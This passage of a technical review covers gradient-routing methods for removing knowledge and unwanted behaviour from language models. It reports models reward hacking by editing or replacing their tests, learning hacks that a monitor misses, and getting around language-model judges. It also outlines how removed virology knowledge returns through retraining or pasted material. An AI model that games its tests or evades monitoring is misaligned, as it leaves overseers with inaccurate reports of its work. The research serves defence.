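| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Branching, all weights fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Branching with LoRA | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Retraining raised the ratio by 0.08 or 0.09 for filtering, GRAM and both kinds of branching. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge of the removed topics, so a rise of this size reflects what a model can learn from 128 sequences. The MaxEnt model's ratio rose by 0.14, almost to that of an ordinary model, which suggests that it had kept most of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

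### Virology in a larger model

The virology experiment tested whether labeling only 20 tokens could produce a lasting removal in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues trained the model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages, plus roughly half of the biology texts that accompany the WMDP questions.

After deleting the reserved neurons, they repaired the model with 32 steps on web pages, a total of about 4.2 million tokens. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two of the biology texts and measured its loss on others:

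| Test text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology texts | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| Biology texts without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| General web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The lasting increase of 0.18 on the biology texts means the model typically gave the correct token a probability about 17% lower than before the ablation. On web pages the drop was about 3%.

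These figures overstate the difference between the two kinds of text, because the retraining was unequal. The model saw 4,096 different sequences of web text but only two biology texts, repeated many times. After a reader pointed this out, the researchers agreed and changed the test. They retrained the ablated model on its original training mixture, which includes some of the biology texts, and repeated this 12 times with different samples. The loss on web pages returned almost to its starting point, while the loss on biology stayed about 0.1 above its starting point, so the lasting effect shrank by nearly half.

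The experiment still lacks two models for comparison, one trained on filtered data and one trained without routing that has the same number of neurons deleted. An increase of 0.1 shows that some damage to the model's performance on biology remained after the repair, but not how closely the model resembles one that never saw the texts.

### Retraining until the knowledge returns

For the Wikipedia models, Shilov and colleagues used a much larger budget. They fine-tuned all the weights on batches that were half biology and half other articles, with about 260,000 biology tokens per step. They counted the steps each model needed to match the biology loss of the model trained on unfiltered data:

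| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM took seven times as many steps as RMU and the same number as the strict filter. The 25-step gap between SGTM and the weak filter means little, because every figure is a multiple of 25 and the gap may be a single measurement interval.

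The 92 million tokens the SGTM model needed to relearn biology amount to about two thirds of the 137 million tokens of biology articles in the whole training set, so retraining did not simply reconnect existing knowledge, as it seems to have done for RMU. But the 350 steps were only 3.6% of the length of the original training. Removal makes the knowledge harder to regain, but someone with enough biology text and a modest amount of computing power can still do it, though text on a dangerous subject would be harder to collect than encyclopedia articles.

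Results for filtered models under long fine-tuning vary with the model and the measure. The 6.9-billion-parameter filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biological-threat text, more than three times the amount that restored the Wikipedia models. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues tested a much larger model on a narrower subject. Roland and colleagues cite this work and warn that even filtered models should partly recover if an attacker has much more data or computing power than their own tests allowed.

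### Does resistance grow with model size?

In their scaling experiment, Roland and colleagues retrained each model on 512 sequences from each of the three removed subjects. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Both became more resistant as the models grew. Retraining restored much of the missing performance in the smallest models but made little difference in the largest.

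The fixed size of the retraining set accounts for at least part of this trend, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. They gave larger models more training text but kept the retraining set at about 500,000 tokens per subject. At roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, with 1% of them spread over four sensitive subjects, the smallest model would train on about 2.5 million tokens per subject and the largest on about 250 million. The retraining set was therefore about 20% of the original amount for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. An attacker trying to restore a larger model could collect more text.

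The comparison between methods does not have this weakness, because GRAM and filtering were tested with the same budget at each size. It is good evidence that GRAM leaves little easily recoverable knowledge behind, at least when all the labels are correct. GRAM's relearning tests did not include the model with half its labels missing, where routing has its main advantage over filtering.

### Whether damaged models just learn slowly

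A small recovery after retraining can be misleading, because a damaged network may relearn a subject slowly for reasons unrelated to that subject. It starts from worse performance, and part of each update repairs its general weaknesses. In the story test, DEMix's ratio on removed topics rose by only 0.04 after retraining, the smallest change of any method, but DEMix also scored just 0.25 on core stories. Roland and colleagues attribute its small recovery to poor learning overall.

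This objection is more serious for SGTM than for GRAM, whose core performance was close to that of filtering. SGTM's general knowledge was worse than that of either filtered model, and half of the text in each retraining batch was unrelated to biology.

Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training to check whether SGTM resisted relearning because biology knowledge had been removed or only because the model was weaker overall. They used the weak-filter model from step 8,500 and the strict-filter model from step 8,000, out of 9,689 steps. Both were slightly worse at general knowledge than the finished SGTM model. If general weakness alone explained SGTM's resistance, these models should have relearned biology at least as slowly, even though some biology had remained in their training data.

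SGTM took as many steps to recover as the undertrained weak-filter model. It kept a higher biology loss than the undertrained strict-filter model for about the first 100 steps. SGTM was therefore no less durable than filtering in these comparisons, which account for general damage.

The detailed curves give less support to the claim that SGTM removes more than a filter does. The SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first, but only until it reached that of the matched weak-filter model, and then the two followed the same course. The extra biology that SGTM removed thus seems to return first. Shilov and colleagues argue that the slow later recovery points to "a structural interference with re-learning the target knowledge." The curves don't show such interference, because the filtered model recovered just as slowly without a reserved region.

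SGTM's higher biology loss hinders people who use the released model as it is, but someone who retrains it on tens of millions of tokens gets about the same result as from a filtered model. A developer worried mainly about retraining therefore has little reason to accept SGTM's poorer general knowledge. The Wikipedia test doesn't show whether this would change if the filter missed more of the forget data.

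### More durable forms of unlearning

RMU and MaxEnt are the only post-hoc methods in these relearning tests, and other methods might resist relearning better. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues applied RMU for 250 steps with batches of four texts, which is very little training compared with the 13 million biology tokens that reversed it. They do not report whether a stronger application of RMU would have lasted longer.

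Cloud and colleagues mention Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which fine-tunes a model so that its safeguards survive later tampering. The relearning tests of ERA, SGTM and GRAM don't include it. The results therefore show that routing beats two common ways of suppressing knowledge, but they don't show that every post-hoc method would fail.

Another approach combines unlearning with distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Roland and colleagues cite *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee, Foote and colleagues, for the point that a capability is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Distillation offers a way around this problem. If a network no longer displays its knowledge of virology after unlearning, a new network trained only on its outputs has little opportunity to acquire that knowledge, even if the old network's weights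 still contain it.

Distillation can start from an existing model, whereas SGTM and GRAM have to shape the model during pretraining. But it requires training a second network, which can only be as good as the outputs it learns from. Neither Shilov and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues compare their method with distillation, so it is unclear which gives more durable removal for the same amount of computation.

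### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A user can sometimes restore a missing capability without changing any weights, by putting the missing information in the prompt and letting the model apply its general abilities to it. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov et al., 2024), which Shilov and colleagues cite, argues that models remain open to this kind of in-context attack after knowledge removal.

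A model whose virology knowledge was removed may be unable to name the proteins a virus uses to enter a cell, but a user could paste in a review article that describes them. The attention heads then carry the information from the article to the words the model is writing, as they do with any text. If the model can still follow a scientific argument and plan an experiment, it may be able to answer questions it failed without the article. Ablation does not prevent this, because the model now gets the information from its activations and doesn't need the deleted weights.

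The attack works only if the user already has the right material, knows that it is relevant, and can fit it in the prompt. Facts are also easier to supply this way than the background needed to understand them. A model connected to a search engine could find some of the material itself, which would make the attack easier.

Shilov and colleagues did not test SGTM against this attack. The attack might work better against SGTM than against strict filtering, because SGTM retains more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. A model with knowledge of medicine and chemistry could probably make better use of a supplied virology article than a model without it. Shilov and colleagues expect the attack to work, so they present removal as one of several layers of protection. Another layer could be a classifier that checks prompts for hazardous documents that users paste in.

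### Training without masks before the ablation

All the relearning tests start after the developer has deleted the forget parameters. A separate problem arises if the developer keeps training the whole model without masks before deleting them. Developers normally train a pretrained model further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. If they keep a removable virology module for authorised users, this training may change both the module and the core.

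No published experiment appears to have tested whether localisation survives further training. Shilov and colleagues ablate their models straight after pretraining, and Roland and colleagues leave the question open for GRAM.

Removal could fail after further training in two ways. The core might learn information that was previously stored only in the module, so that switching off the module no longer removes it. The core might also come to depend on the module for general text, so that switching off the module damages the whole model. SGTM and GRAM guard against this dependence by running some batches of retain data without the forget parameters, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include such batches.

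A model with two numbers shows how the core could gain knowledge even when the prediction is already correct. Let a be the core's contribution to a prediction about virology and b the module's, so that the output is a + b. Both receive the same gradient, because both add directly to the output. With learning rate η, weight decay λ and a shared push g from the data, each step without masks gives

a ← (1 − ηλ)a + ηg

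b ← (1 − ηλ)b + ηg

b − a ← (1 − ηλ)(b − a)

The push from the data cancels in the last line, so the difference between the two parts shrinks at a rate that depends only on η and λ. If the training data still contain virology, g keeps the total near its target while weight decay makes the two contributions equal, so the core gains what the module loses. If the data contain no virology, both contributions shrink and the core gains nothing.

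With the Wikipedia run's highest learning rate (0.006) and its weight decay (0.1), the difference halves about every 1,150 steps. At a learning rate a hundred times lower, closer to what developers use for fine-tuning, halving it would take about 115,000 steps. This suggests a short fine-tuning run would do little harm through weight decay alone, but a long second phase of pretraining could do a lot. These figures are only a rough guide, because real modules and cores are not interchangeable in this way and Adam scales their updates differently.

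Fine-tuning on new material is a more immediate risk. If it trains the model to give fuller answers about viruses, the target for a + b might rise from 2 to 2.4. The error of 0.4 trains the module and the core equally, so the core gains 0.2. Absorption limits this gain only where the module already predicts the new text well. A module trained on research papers may not help much with the format of a laboratory question and its answer, even if it encodes the underlying facts.

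Existing experiments offer mixed, indirect evidence. In the Wikipedia run, SGTM localised most of the biology even though about 87% of the text trained the entire network without masks. But masked steps continued throughout that run and could have corrected any drift. In the GRAM experiments on children's stories, when every batch on a sensitive topic also updated the core, much more of the knowledge remained after the modules were turned off. Those updates continued throughout training, so the result does not show how much a short unmasked phase at the end would weaken the removal.

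A developer could avoid the problem by ablating first and fine-tuning afterwards. This is simple when nobody should have the capability, provided that the fine-tuning data do not teach it again. For access control, the developer would have to fine-tune each version of the model separately, up to 16 versions for four sensitive subjects, which gives up part of the saving that GRAM offers. The developer could also keep the masks during fine-tuning, but the new data would then need labels as well.

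### When the target is a tendency

Fine-tuning after ablation is harder to justify when the developer wants to remove a tendency instead of knowledge. Cloud and colleagues define a capability as the processing a network needs to do something, and a disposition as the processing that determines whether it does so. A security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills, so removing the hacker's skills would also remove many of the researcher's. Cloud and colleagues speculate that the disposition to hack for harmful ends would be easier to place in a separate region.

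But the rest of the network would still have the skills, and further training after ablation could be enough to make it use them. Even a little training might change what the network tends to do, which rules out the kind of repair that ERA relies on. The network also has to behave coherently right after ablation, in situations where the ablated region used to help choose its actions. Cloud and colleagues see this sudden change as the main difficulty in removing dispositions, whereas the main difficulty with capabilities is separating them.

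## Reinforcement learning with incomplete detection of bad behaviour

Models can pick up unwanted tendencies in reinforcement learning, where they learn from a reward. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting. The policy attempts a task, a reward function scores the trajectory, and training makes high-scoring trajectories more likely. Methods that do this by following a gradient are policy-gradient methods. The simplest, REINFORCE, changes the parameters θ after each trajectory τ by

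θ ← θ + η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(τ)

Here π(τ) is the probability the policy gave to its actions in τ, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. Training makes the trajectory more likely if the advantage, r − b, is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Developers often train language models with a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. To get each answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

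### Why a penalty can teach undetected hacking

In *Steering RL Training*, the language model Qwen3-4B earns reward for solving programming problems, but it can also earn it by overwriting the function that tests its solutions. It started doing this within about 100 training steps in every run, and it reward hacked 79% of the time when tested.

That benchmark includes two common ways of using a monitor against such behaviour. A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward of every flagged trajectory, or exclude flagged trajectories from the updates. With either method, hacks that the monitor misses still receive the full reward.

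Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task in which a model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" A correct answer earns 1.0. Because of a flaw in the reward function, an answer to a colour question also earns 0.1 for each of the words *indeed*, *actually*, *exactly* and *quite*. The monitor flags all of these words except *indeed*. The last column shows the effect of a penalty of 2, one of the sizes they tried in their toy tasks:

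| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −0.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −1.9 |

Answers containing *actually* and *indeed* receive the same reward without the penalty, but with it, those containing *indeed* receive the highest reward. Once the model has stopped writing *actually*, its correct answers differ only in whether they contain *indeed*. In a group with two plain correct answers and two containing *indeed*, the mean reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. GRPO therefore gives the plain answers an advantage of −1 and the others +1, so a reward difference of 0.1 strongly reinforces the undetected hack. Screening has the same effect because it also removes the flagged answers, so GRPO compares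 only the other two kinds.

This argument does not apply to every imperfect monitor. If a hack adds 0.1 to the reward but incurs a penalty of 2 when the monitor catches it, its expected benefit is 0.1 − 2q, where q is the chance of detection. This is positive only if q is below 5%, so a monitor that misses half of all hacks at random would still discourage hacking. The problem arises when the monitor has a systematic blind spot and the policy can learn which hacks fall inside it, because q is zero for those hacks.

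Ward and colleagues cite examples of policies trained against language-model judges. Some learned hacks too subtle for the judge to notice, and others learned to impersonate the judge or get around it. For their own experiments, Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties lead to undetected hacking, and they did not measure how often this happens in practice.

Gradient routing leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to choose which parameters learn from each trajectory. The policy still gets the same reward for *actually* and *indeed*, so it gains nothing by switching to the word that the monitor misses. Cloud and colleagues argue that this avoids Goodharting, in which a model trained on an imperfect measure learns to exploit that measure's limits. But nothing discourages the policy from hacking during training, so the developer has to delete the parameters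 that hold the hacking behaviour afterwards. The monitor's mistakes still affect what the remaining parameters learn.

### A gridworld in which the policy can see the labels

Cloud and colleagues first tested this idea in 2024 with a small network trained from scratch. Its policy moves around a 5 × 5 grid with a diamond in one square and a ghost in another. An episode ends when the policy reaches either one or after 32 steps. The researchers wanted the policy to go to the diamond and not the ghost.

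Each of the two squares has a label with probability p, independently of the other. When the policy reaches a labelled square, the reward function receives the square's type; otherwise, it receives only the fact that the policy reached one of the two squares. The policy observes the whole grid, including which squares have labels, so it can behave differently when the reward function won't receive a square's type. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a related behaviour, in which a model adapts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards.

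No reward function can specify the desired behaviour in this environment. An unlabelled diamond and an unlabelled ghost must earn the same reward, because the reward function cannot distinguish them. If that reward is positive, the policy does best by going to whichever is closer. If it is zero or negative, the policy gains nothing by going to an unlabelled diamond.

The policy network contains two small expert networks, E_D for the diamond and E_G for the ghost, and a gate that mixes their outputs. For a grid state s, the mixture is

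h(s) = Γ(s) · E_D(s) + (1 − Γ(s)) · E_G(s)

where the gate's value Γ(s) lies between 0 and 1. A final layer turns h(s) into probabilities for the four possible moves.

When an episode ends at a labelled diamond, stop-gradient operators stop the reward's learning signal from reaching the ghost expert and the gate, so only the diamond expert and the final layer learn from the reward. An extra loss term trains the gate to favour the diamond expert. When an episode ends at a labelled ghost, the two experts swap roles. Episodes without a label update the whole network as usual. After training, Cloud and colleagues set Γ to 1 everywhere, which removes the ghost expert's influence.

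They compared this with two ordinary policies, each with a single expert and no gate. Naive training penalises only labelled ghosts, and data filtering discards every episode that ends at an unlabelled square:

| Episode ends at | Reward with routing | Naive training | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labelled ghost | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unlabelled square | 1 | 1 | Discarded |
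| Neither square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Results with 1%, 5% and 10% of squares labelled

To evaluate the policies, Cloud and colleagues gave 1 point for reaching the diamond and −1 for reaching the ghost, discounted by 3% per step.

At p = 1%, 98% of grids have no label on either square. The diamond expert still learned something useful and outperformed both alternatives. At p = 5%, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as many labels.

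The learning curves at 10% show that the naive policy learned to avoid labelled ghosts, but Cloud and colleagues report that it went to the ghost whenever the ghost was closer and unlabelled. Naive training scored better at higher values of p mostly because more of the test grids had labels, and it still behaved badly where labels were missing.

Policies trained with data filtering failed to learn the right behaviour whenever p was below 40%, however long training continued. This is probably because the policy's choices determine which episodes the filter keeps. In a grid with no labelled square, the filter keeps only episodes in which the policy reaches nothing, so the policy is never rewarded for going to the diamond there. At p = 10%, 81% of grids have no labelled square.

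For a fairer test of filtering, Cloud and colleagues trained a policy on a random 10% of episodes with the type of every square revealed. A real developer in this setting could not do this, because the necessary labels would not exist. This policy took three to four times as many training steps to match the routed policy's performance, but its final score was about 0.2 higher. The routed policy almost never set out for the ghost, but it walked into the ghost when that was on the shortest path to the diamond. Training gave it no incentive to go around, because both squares earned the same reward.

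Both the gate and the masks contributed to this result. With the gate fixed at 0.5, the experts partly specialised early in training, but on average this specialisation faded. With the gate but no routing, they did not specialise reliably. Cloud and colleagues suggest that routing reduces the noise from the gate's poor outputs at the start of training.

### A stronger version of naive training

*Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight Experiment* reproduces the gridworld experiment and challenges the comparison with naive training. In the reproduction, the naive policy first improved and then got worse as it learned to exploit the missing labels. Early stopping avoids much of this decline by evaluating the policy at intervals on held-out labelled episodes and keeping the version that does best.

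With early stopping, naive training mostly matched routing. At 1% labelling, over eight runs, it did slightly worse and did not reach routing's best performance at any point in training. Routing's large lead reported in 2024 therefore came partly from comparing the methods only at the end of training.

Early stopping might be harder to use in a realistic setting. The reserved episodes all have labels, so a policy that behaves well only where labels exist should still score well on them. The scores may show that the policy has stopped improving, but are unlikely to show directly that it has begun to exploit missing labels. The reserved episodes also have to represent the situations in which the developer will use the policy, and reserving them leaves fewer labels for training.

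The reproduction also disputes the term "scalable oversight", which Cloud and colleagues use for training a model well despite a limited ability to supervise it. Other research under that name, such as having models debate before a human judge, is meant to improve people's ability to evaluate a model. The gridworld experiment instead assumes a few fully reliable labels. The reproduction describes this as closer to semi-supervised reinforcement learning and suggests other baselines, such as penalising the policy when its actions depend on whether labels are present.

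### Acting sensibly after ablation

Removing the ghost expert leaves the diamond expert in sole control in situations where the two experts used to share control. Suppose the ghost is one step away and the diamond is on the far side of the grid. During training, the gate may have given the ghost expert most of the control in such positions, so the diamond expert received little training on them. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the remaining policy to behave coherently in these situations and that it will not always do so.

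The diamond expert performed well in a 5 × 5 grid, where every position resembles many others, but a language model without its forget parameters could produce broken text or start a task in a way it cannot finish. Because ordinary fine-tuning might bring back the unwanted tendency, Cloud and colleagues suggest repairing the policy only with data with high-quality labels. GRAFT does something similar, but throughout training rather than at the end.

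### The two adapters in GRAFT

GRAFT starts from a pretrained language model whose weights stay frozen. Ward and colleagues add a retain adapter g_R and a forget adapter g_F, of equal size, to every MLP in the model. For an incoming vector x, each block then computes

MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

Each adapter is a small MLP with its own neurons. Its output weights start at zero, so it has no effect at first. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter has 64 neurons per block, and the two adapters together add about 0.7% to the model's parameters.

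Ward and colleagues also tested LoRA adapters but found that they separated behaviours less well. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix W change it to W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If each Δ could be any matrix, the loss would depend only on their sum, so any example that trains both would give them the same gradient. Ward and colleagues expect a weaker form of this effect in real LoRA adapters, which would make them become similar. Small MLPs avoid the problem because each has its own hidden neurons. Roland and colleagues saw little difference between LoRA and MLP modules in GRAM, perhaps because two GRAM modules rarely learn from the same labelled text.

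### One training step

GRAFT repeats the following steps until training ends:

1. With both adapters on, the model writes groups of answers in the target environment, where reward hacking is possible. With only the retain adapter on, it also writes answers in a second environment, the anchor environment.
2. The reward function scores all the answers, and the monitor flags some of those from the target environment without changing their scores.
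3. The training code computes the advantages, leaving flagged answers out of the baseline.
4. Unflagged target answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, with double weight. Anchor answers update only the retain adapter.

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter and deploys the model with the retain adapter. An unflagged answer may still contain a hack, so the absence of a flag is weaker evidence of good behaviour than a diamond label in the gridworld.

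The double weight makes up for the adapter that does not learn, so the monitor does not act as a hidden reward signal. Training then reinforces detected and undetected hacks equally if both adapters influence the model's output about equally. GRAFT's modified Adam optimiser preserves the difference in scale that the double weight creates.

### Why the baseline leaves out flagged answers

In ordinary GRPO, the advantages in each group sum to zero. If successful hacks get higher rewards than honest answers, they raise the group's mean reward. Suppose a group contains two honest, correct answers with a reward of 1.0 each and two flagged hacks with a reward of 1.1 each. The mean is 1.05, so both correct answers have a negative advantage. The retain adapter learns only from these two answers, so it would learn only to make correct answers less likely. Ward and colleagues found that such negative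 average advantages made the deployed model less stable.

GRAFT therefore uses the mean reward of the unflagged answers as the baseline. In this group that mean is 1.0, so the correct answers have an advantage of zero and the flagged ones have a positive advantage. If every answer in a group is flagged, the baseline is the mean of the whole group. The standard deviation always includes all the answers.

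In an ordinary policy gradient, the choice of baseline does not change the average update. Subtracting a constant b from every reward changes the expected gradient by −b · E[∇ log π], and this is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1. With routing, the retain adapter sees only the unflagged answers, for which the same term is generally not zero. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, lowering the baseline by δ adds these terms to the expected updates:

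retain adapter: δ · ∇_R P(unflagged)

forget adapter: δ · ∇_F P(flagged)

Here P(flagged) is the probability that the monitor flags an answer, P(unflagged) is the probability that it does not, and ∇_R and ∇_F are gradients with respect to the weights of the retain and forget adapters. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the extra terms push in opposite directions. They cancel in the combined model if both adapters affect it equally, but they push the retain adapter towards unflagged answers and the forget adapter towards flagged ones. This should help to separate the adapters, although the unflagged answers include undetected hacks.

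Ward and colleagues note that the new baseline leaves the learned policy only approximately unchanged. The baseline includes an answer's own reward only if the answer is unflagged. With n unflagged answers in a group, this multiplies their advantages by 1 − 1/n compared with a baseline that leaves out each answer's own reward, while the advantages of flagged answers do not shrink. The effect is small in a group of 32 where half the answers are flagged, but if only one answer is unflagged, its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

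### Training the model in its deployed form

Without anchor updates, the model would write every training answer with the forget adapter on, and the retain adapter could come to depend on the forget adapter. Anchor updates correct this by turning the forget adapter off, as it will be in deployment, while the model writes an answer and learns from it.

Ideally, the anchor environment resembles the target environment but offers no way to hack. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the target task was an arithmetic puzzle set in Python code, and the anchor tasks were ordinary programming problems. If the anchor environment rewarded hacks, the retain adapter would learn them directly, and the deployed model would produce them more often in later anchor answers.

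Ward and colleagues had difficulty finding suitable anchor tasks for their toy environments, including the banana task, so they used the target environment itself and penalized flagged anchor answers. Each training step used 512 target answers and 128 anchor answers, so the reward depended on the monitor for a fifth of the answers. This version of GRAFT is partly a penalty method, but the model gets much less practice at avoiding the monitor than it would if every flagged answer were penalized.

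### The banana answers under GRAFT

Suppose a group consists of the four banana answers. The unflagged answers earn 1.0 and 1.1, so the baseline is 1.05. The population standard deviation of all four rewards is about 0.42. The answer containing *indeed* therefore has an advantage of

(1.1 − 1.05) / 0.42 ≈ 0.12

Multiplying each advantage by an adapter's weight for that answer gives the size and direction of the push on that adapter:

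| Answer | Advantage | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| A banana is actually yellow. (flagged) | +0.12 | 0 | +0.24 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| A banana is actually green. (flagged) | −2.26 | 0 | −4.52 |

The total push is +0.24 towards both *actually* and *indeed*, so training does not make the combined model favour the undetected word. The monitor flagged the wrong answer for the word *actually*, so the retain adapter learns nothing from it, even though it is the most informative answer about the task. The retained model has to learn from unflagged wrong answers that bananas are not green.

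The retain adapter also moves towards the undetected hack and away from the honest answer. If the model kept producing groups like this one, deleting the forget adapter would leave a model that had learned to write *indeed*. Routing prevents detected hacks from training the retain adapter and removes the incentive to avoid the monitor, but the retain adapter can still learn from hacks that the monitor misses. The deployed model will avoid these hacks only if they are rare during training or change the retain adapter very little.

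## Tests of routing against reward hacking in language models

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT in three experiments. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles and a 135-million-parameter model on six simpler tasks. They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding work. The deployed model keeps only the retain adapter, and each experiment measured how much it still hacked when the monitor or the labels had missed some of the hacks.

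### Arithmetic puzzles with tests the model can edit

In the Countdown-Code environment, the model gets a few whole numbers and a target. It has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. For 44, 19 and 35 with a target of 98, the answer is 44 + 19 + 35. The model receives a solution file and a test file and returns edited versions of both. It earns the full reward if its solution passes its own version of the test, so it can cheat in several ways:

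- It can replace the test with one that always passes.
- It can delete the check that each number appears exactly once.
- It can change the numbers or the target in the solution file to get an easier puzzle.

The monitor detects only replaced tests. Ward and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B after a first round of fine-tuning, which made the model explore hacks more consistently. It hacked on 4.7% of puzzles at this point. They then trained it for 200 steps, with eight runs for GRAFT and three for each of the other methods.

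Without intervention, the model learned to replace the test on most puzzles. Two of the three runs collapsed, and the average rate of honest solutions fell far below the starting model's. With a reward penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the number check on about 26% of puzzles. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer with this monitor would see no hacking. Ward and colleagues simulated this developer's choice by picking the run with the highest apparent reward and the fewest flagged hacks. With GRAFT excluded, this rule selected a penalty run that hacked on 28% of puzzles.

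With both adapters active, the model trained with GRAFT replaced the test on up to 38% of puzzles. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, its rate for all kinds of hack was 1.6%. They also trained a version without routing, in which both adapters learned from every answer, and still deleted one at the end. This version solved about as many puzzles as GRAFT but hacked on about 22% of puzzles. The masks therefore account for the drop in hacking, but not for the better puzzle solving.

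It is less clear how much better the model became at the puzzles. According to the main text, GRAFT raised the rate of honest solutions by about 16 percentage points in a clean version of the environment, which had no files to edit and so no way to hack. An appendix table lists task performance as 79.2% for GRAFT and 60.2% for the starting model, a gain of 19 points, but does not specify which version of the puzzles was used. Ward and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures, which may come from different tests. The 16-point gain is safer to use because its test is defined.

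The anchor tasks, ordinary LeetCode programming problems, contributed little here. Training on them alone improved puzzle solving only slightly. In the appendix table, GRAFT without anchor updates reached 77.8% and hacked on 0.4% of puzzles, which is not significantly different from the full method.

### Methods that make hacking unsurprising

Three other methods also leave the reward unchanged. Each uses a temporary change to bring out the unwanted behaviour during training, then removes the change before deployment. Suppose a model chooses between a hack and an honest answer, and gives the hack probability p. When it trains on a recorded hack, the loss is −log p, and the gradient raises the hack's score in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.9 if p is 0.1, but only 0.1 if a temporary change has already raised p to 0.9, so the example has less effect on the weights that the developer will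 keep.

Inoculation prompting makes this change in the prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on coding solutions that all hard-coded the answer to the visible test. They added an instruction asking for this kind of code to each training prompt. Without the instruction at test time, the model hacked less and wrote more correct solutions than a model trained on the same data with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also wrote more correct solutions than it had before training. They suggest that the examples still taught it Python syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

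Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt told the model that it always speaks Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Their explanation, which is similar to the calculation above, is that training changes the model's general behavior less when the prompt makes a trait less surprising.

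An inoculation prompt works only if the model responds to it, and the developer has to know the unwanted behaviour well enough to describe it. The model may also still show the behaviour under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to misbehave on request.

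In preventative steering, the developer adds a fixed vector to the model's activations during training, which pushes the model towards the unwanted behaviour. Ward and colleagues calculated this vector from the average difference in the starting model's activations between trajectories with and without hacks.

On the arithmetic puzzles, inoculation prompting and preventative steering both reduced hacking without eliminating it, and had lower solve rates than GRAFT. The comparison may be slightly unfair to inoculation prompting because Ward and colleagues did not tune its learning rate separately, as they did for GRAFT, the reward penalty and preventative steering. They reused the rate from training without any intervention, where two of three runs had collapsed.

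GRAFT's lead over inoculation prompting disappeared when only half of the puzzles could be hacked. The prompts for the other half said that only the expression counted and that changes to the test would have no effect. Models trained with each method solved about the same share of clean puzzles, and those trained with inoculation prompting hacked as rarely as those trained with GRAFT. Even a model that hacks at every opportunity gets honest practice on the puzzles it can't hack, so a prompt that encourages hacking does less harm than when every puzzle can be hacked.

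The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on the mixture of tasks, because inoculation prompting needs no new parameters or masks. It has also had a larger test. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and others that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a model picks up from narrow training.

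### Inoculation with a fixed adapter

Inoculation adapters are the closest alternative to GRAFT. Riché and colleagues first train a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They freeze it and attach it to the model while they train a second adapter on data that show both wanted and unwanted traits. They then discard the first adapter and deploy the second.

They compared this method with inoculation prompting, preventative steering and two other techniques in nine fine-tuning set-ups across five model families. On average, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than prompting or steering did. Two versions with learned gates, which adjust the adapters' strength for each token, kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The averages were too uncertain to determine how large any advantage was.

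A frozen control adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about the same results as ordinary training. A second control adapter, trained on an unrelated trait, helped in several set-ups, but significantly less than the adapter trained on the relevant trait.

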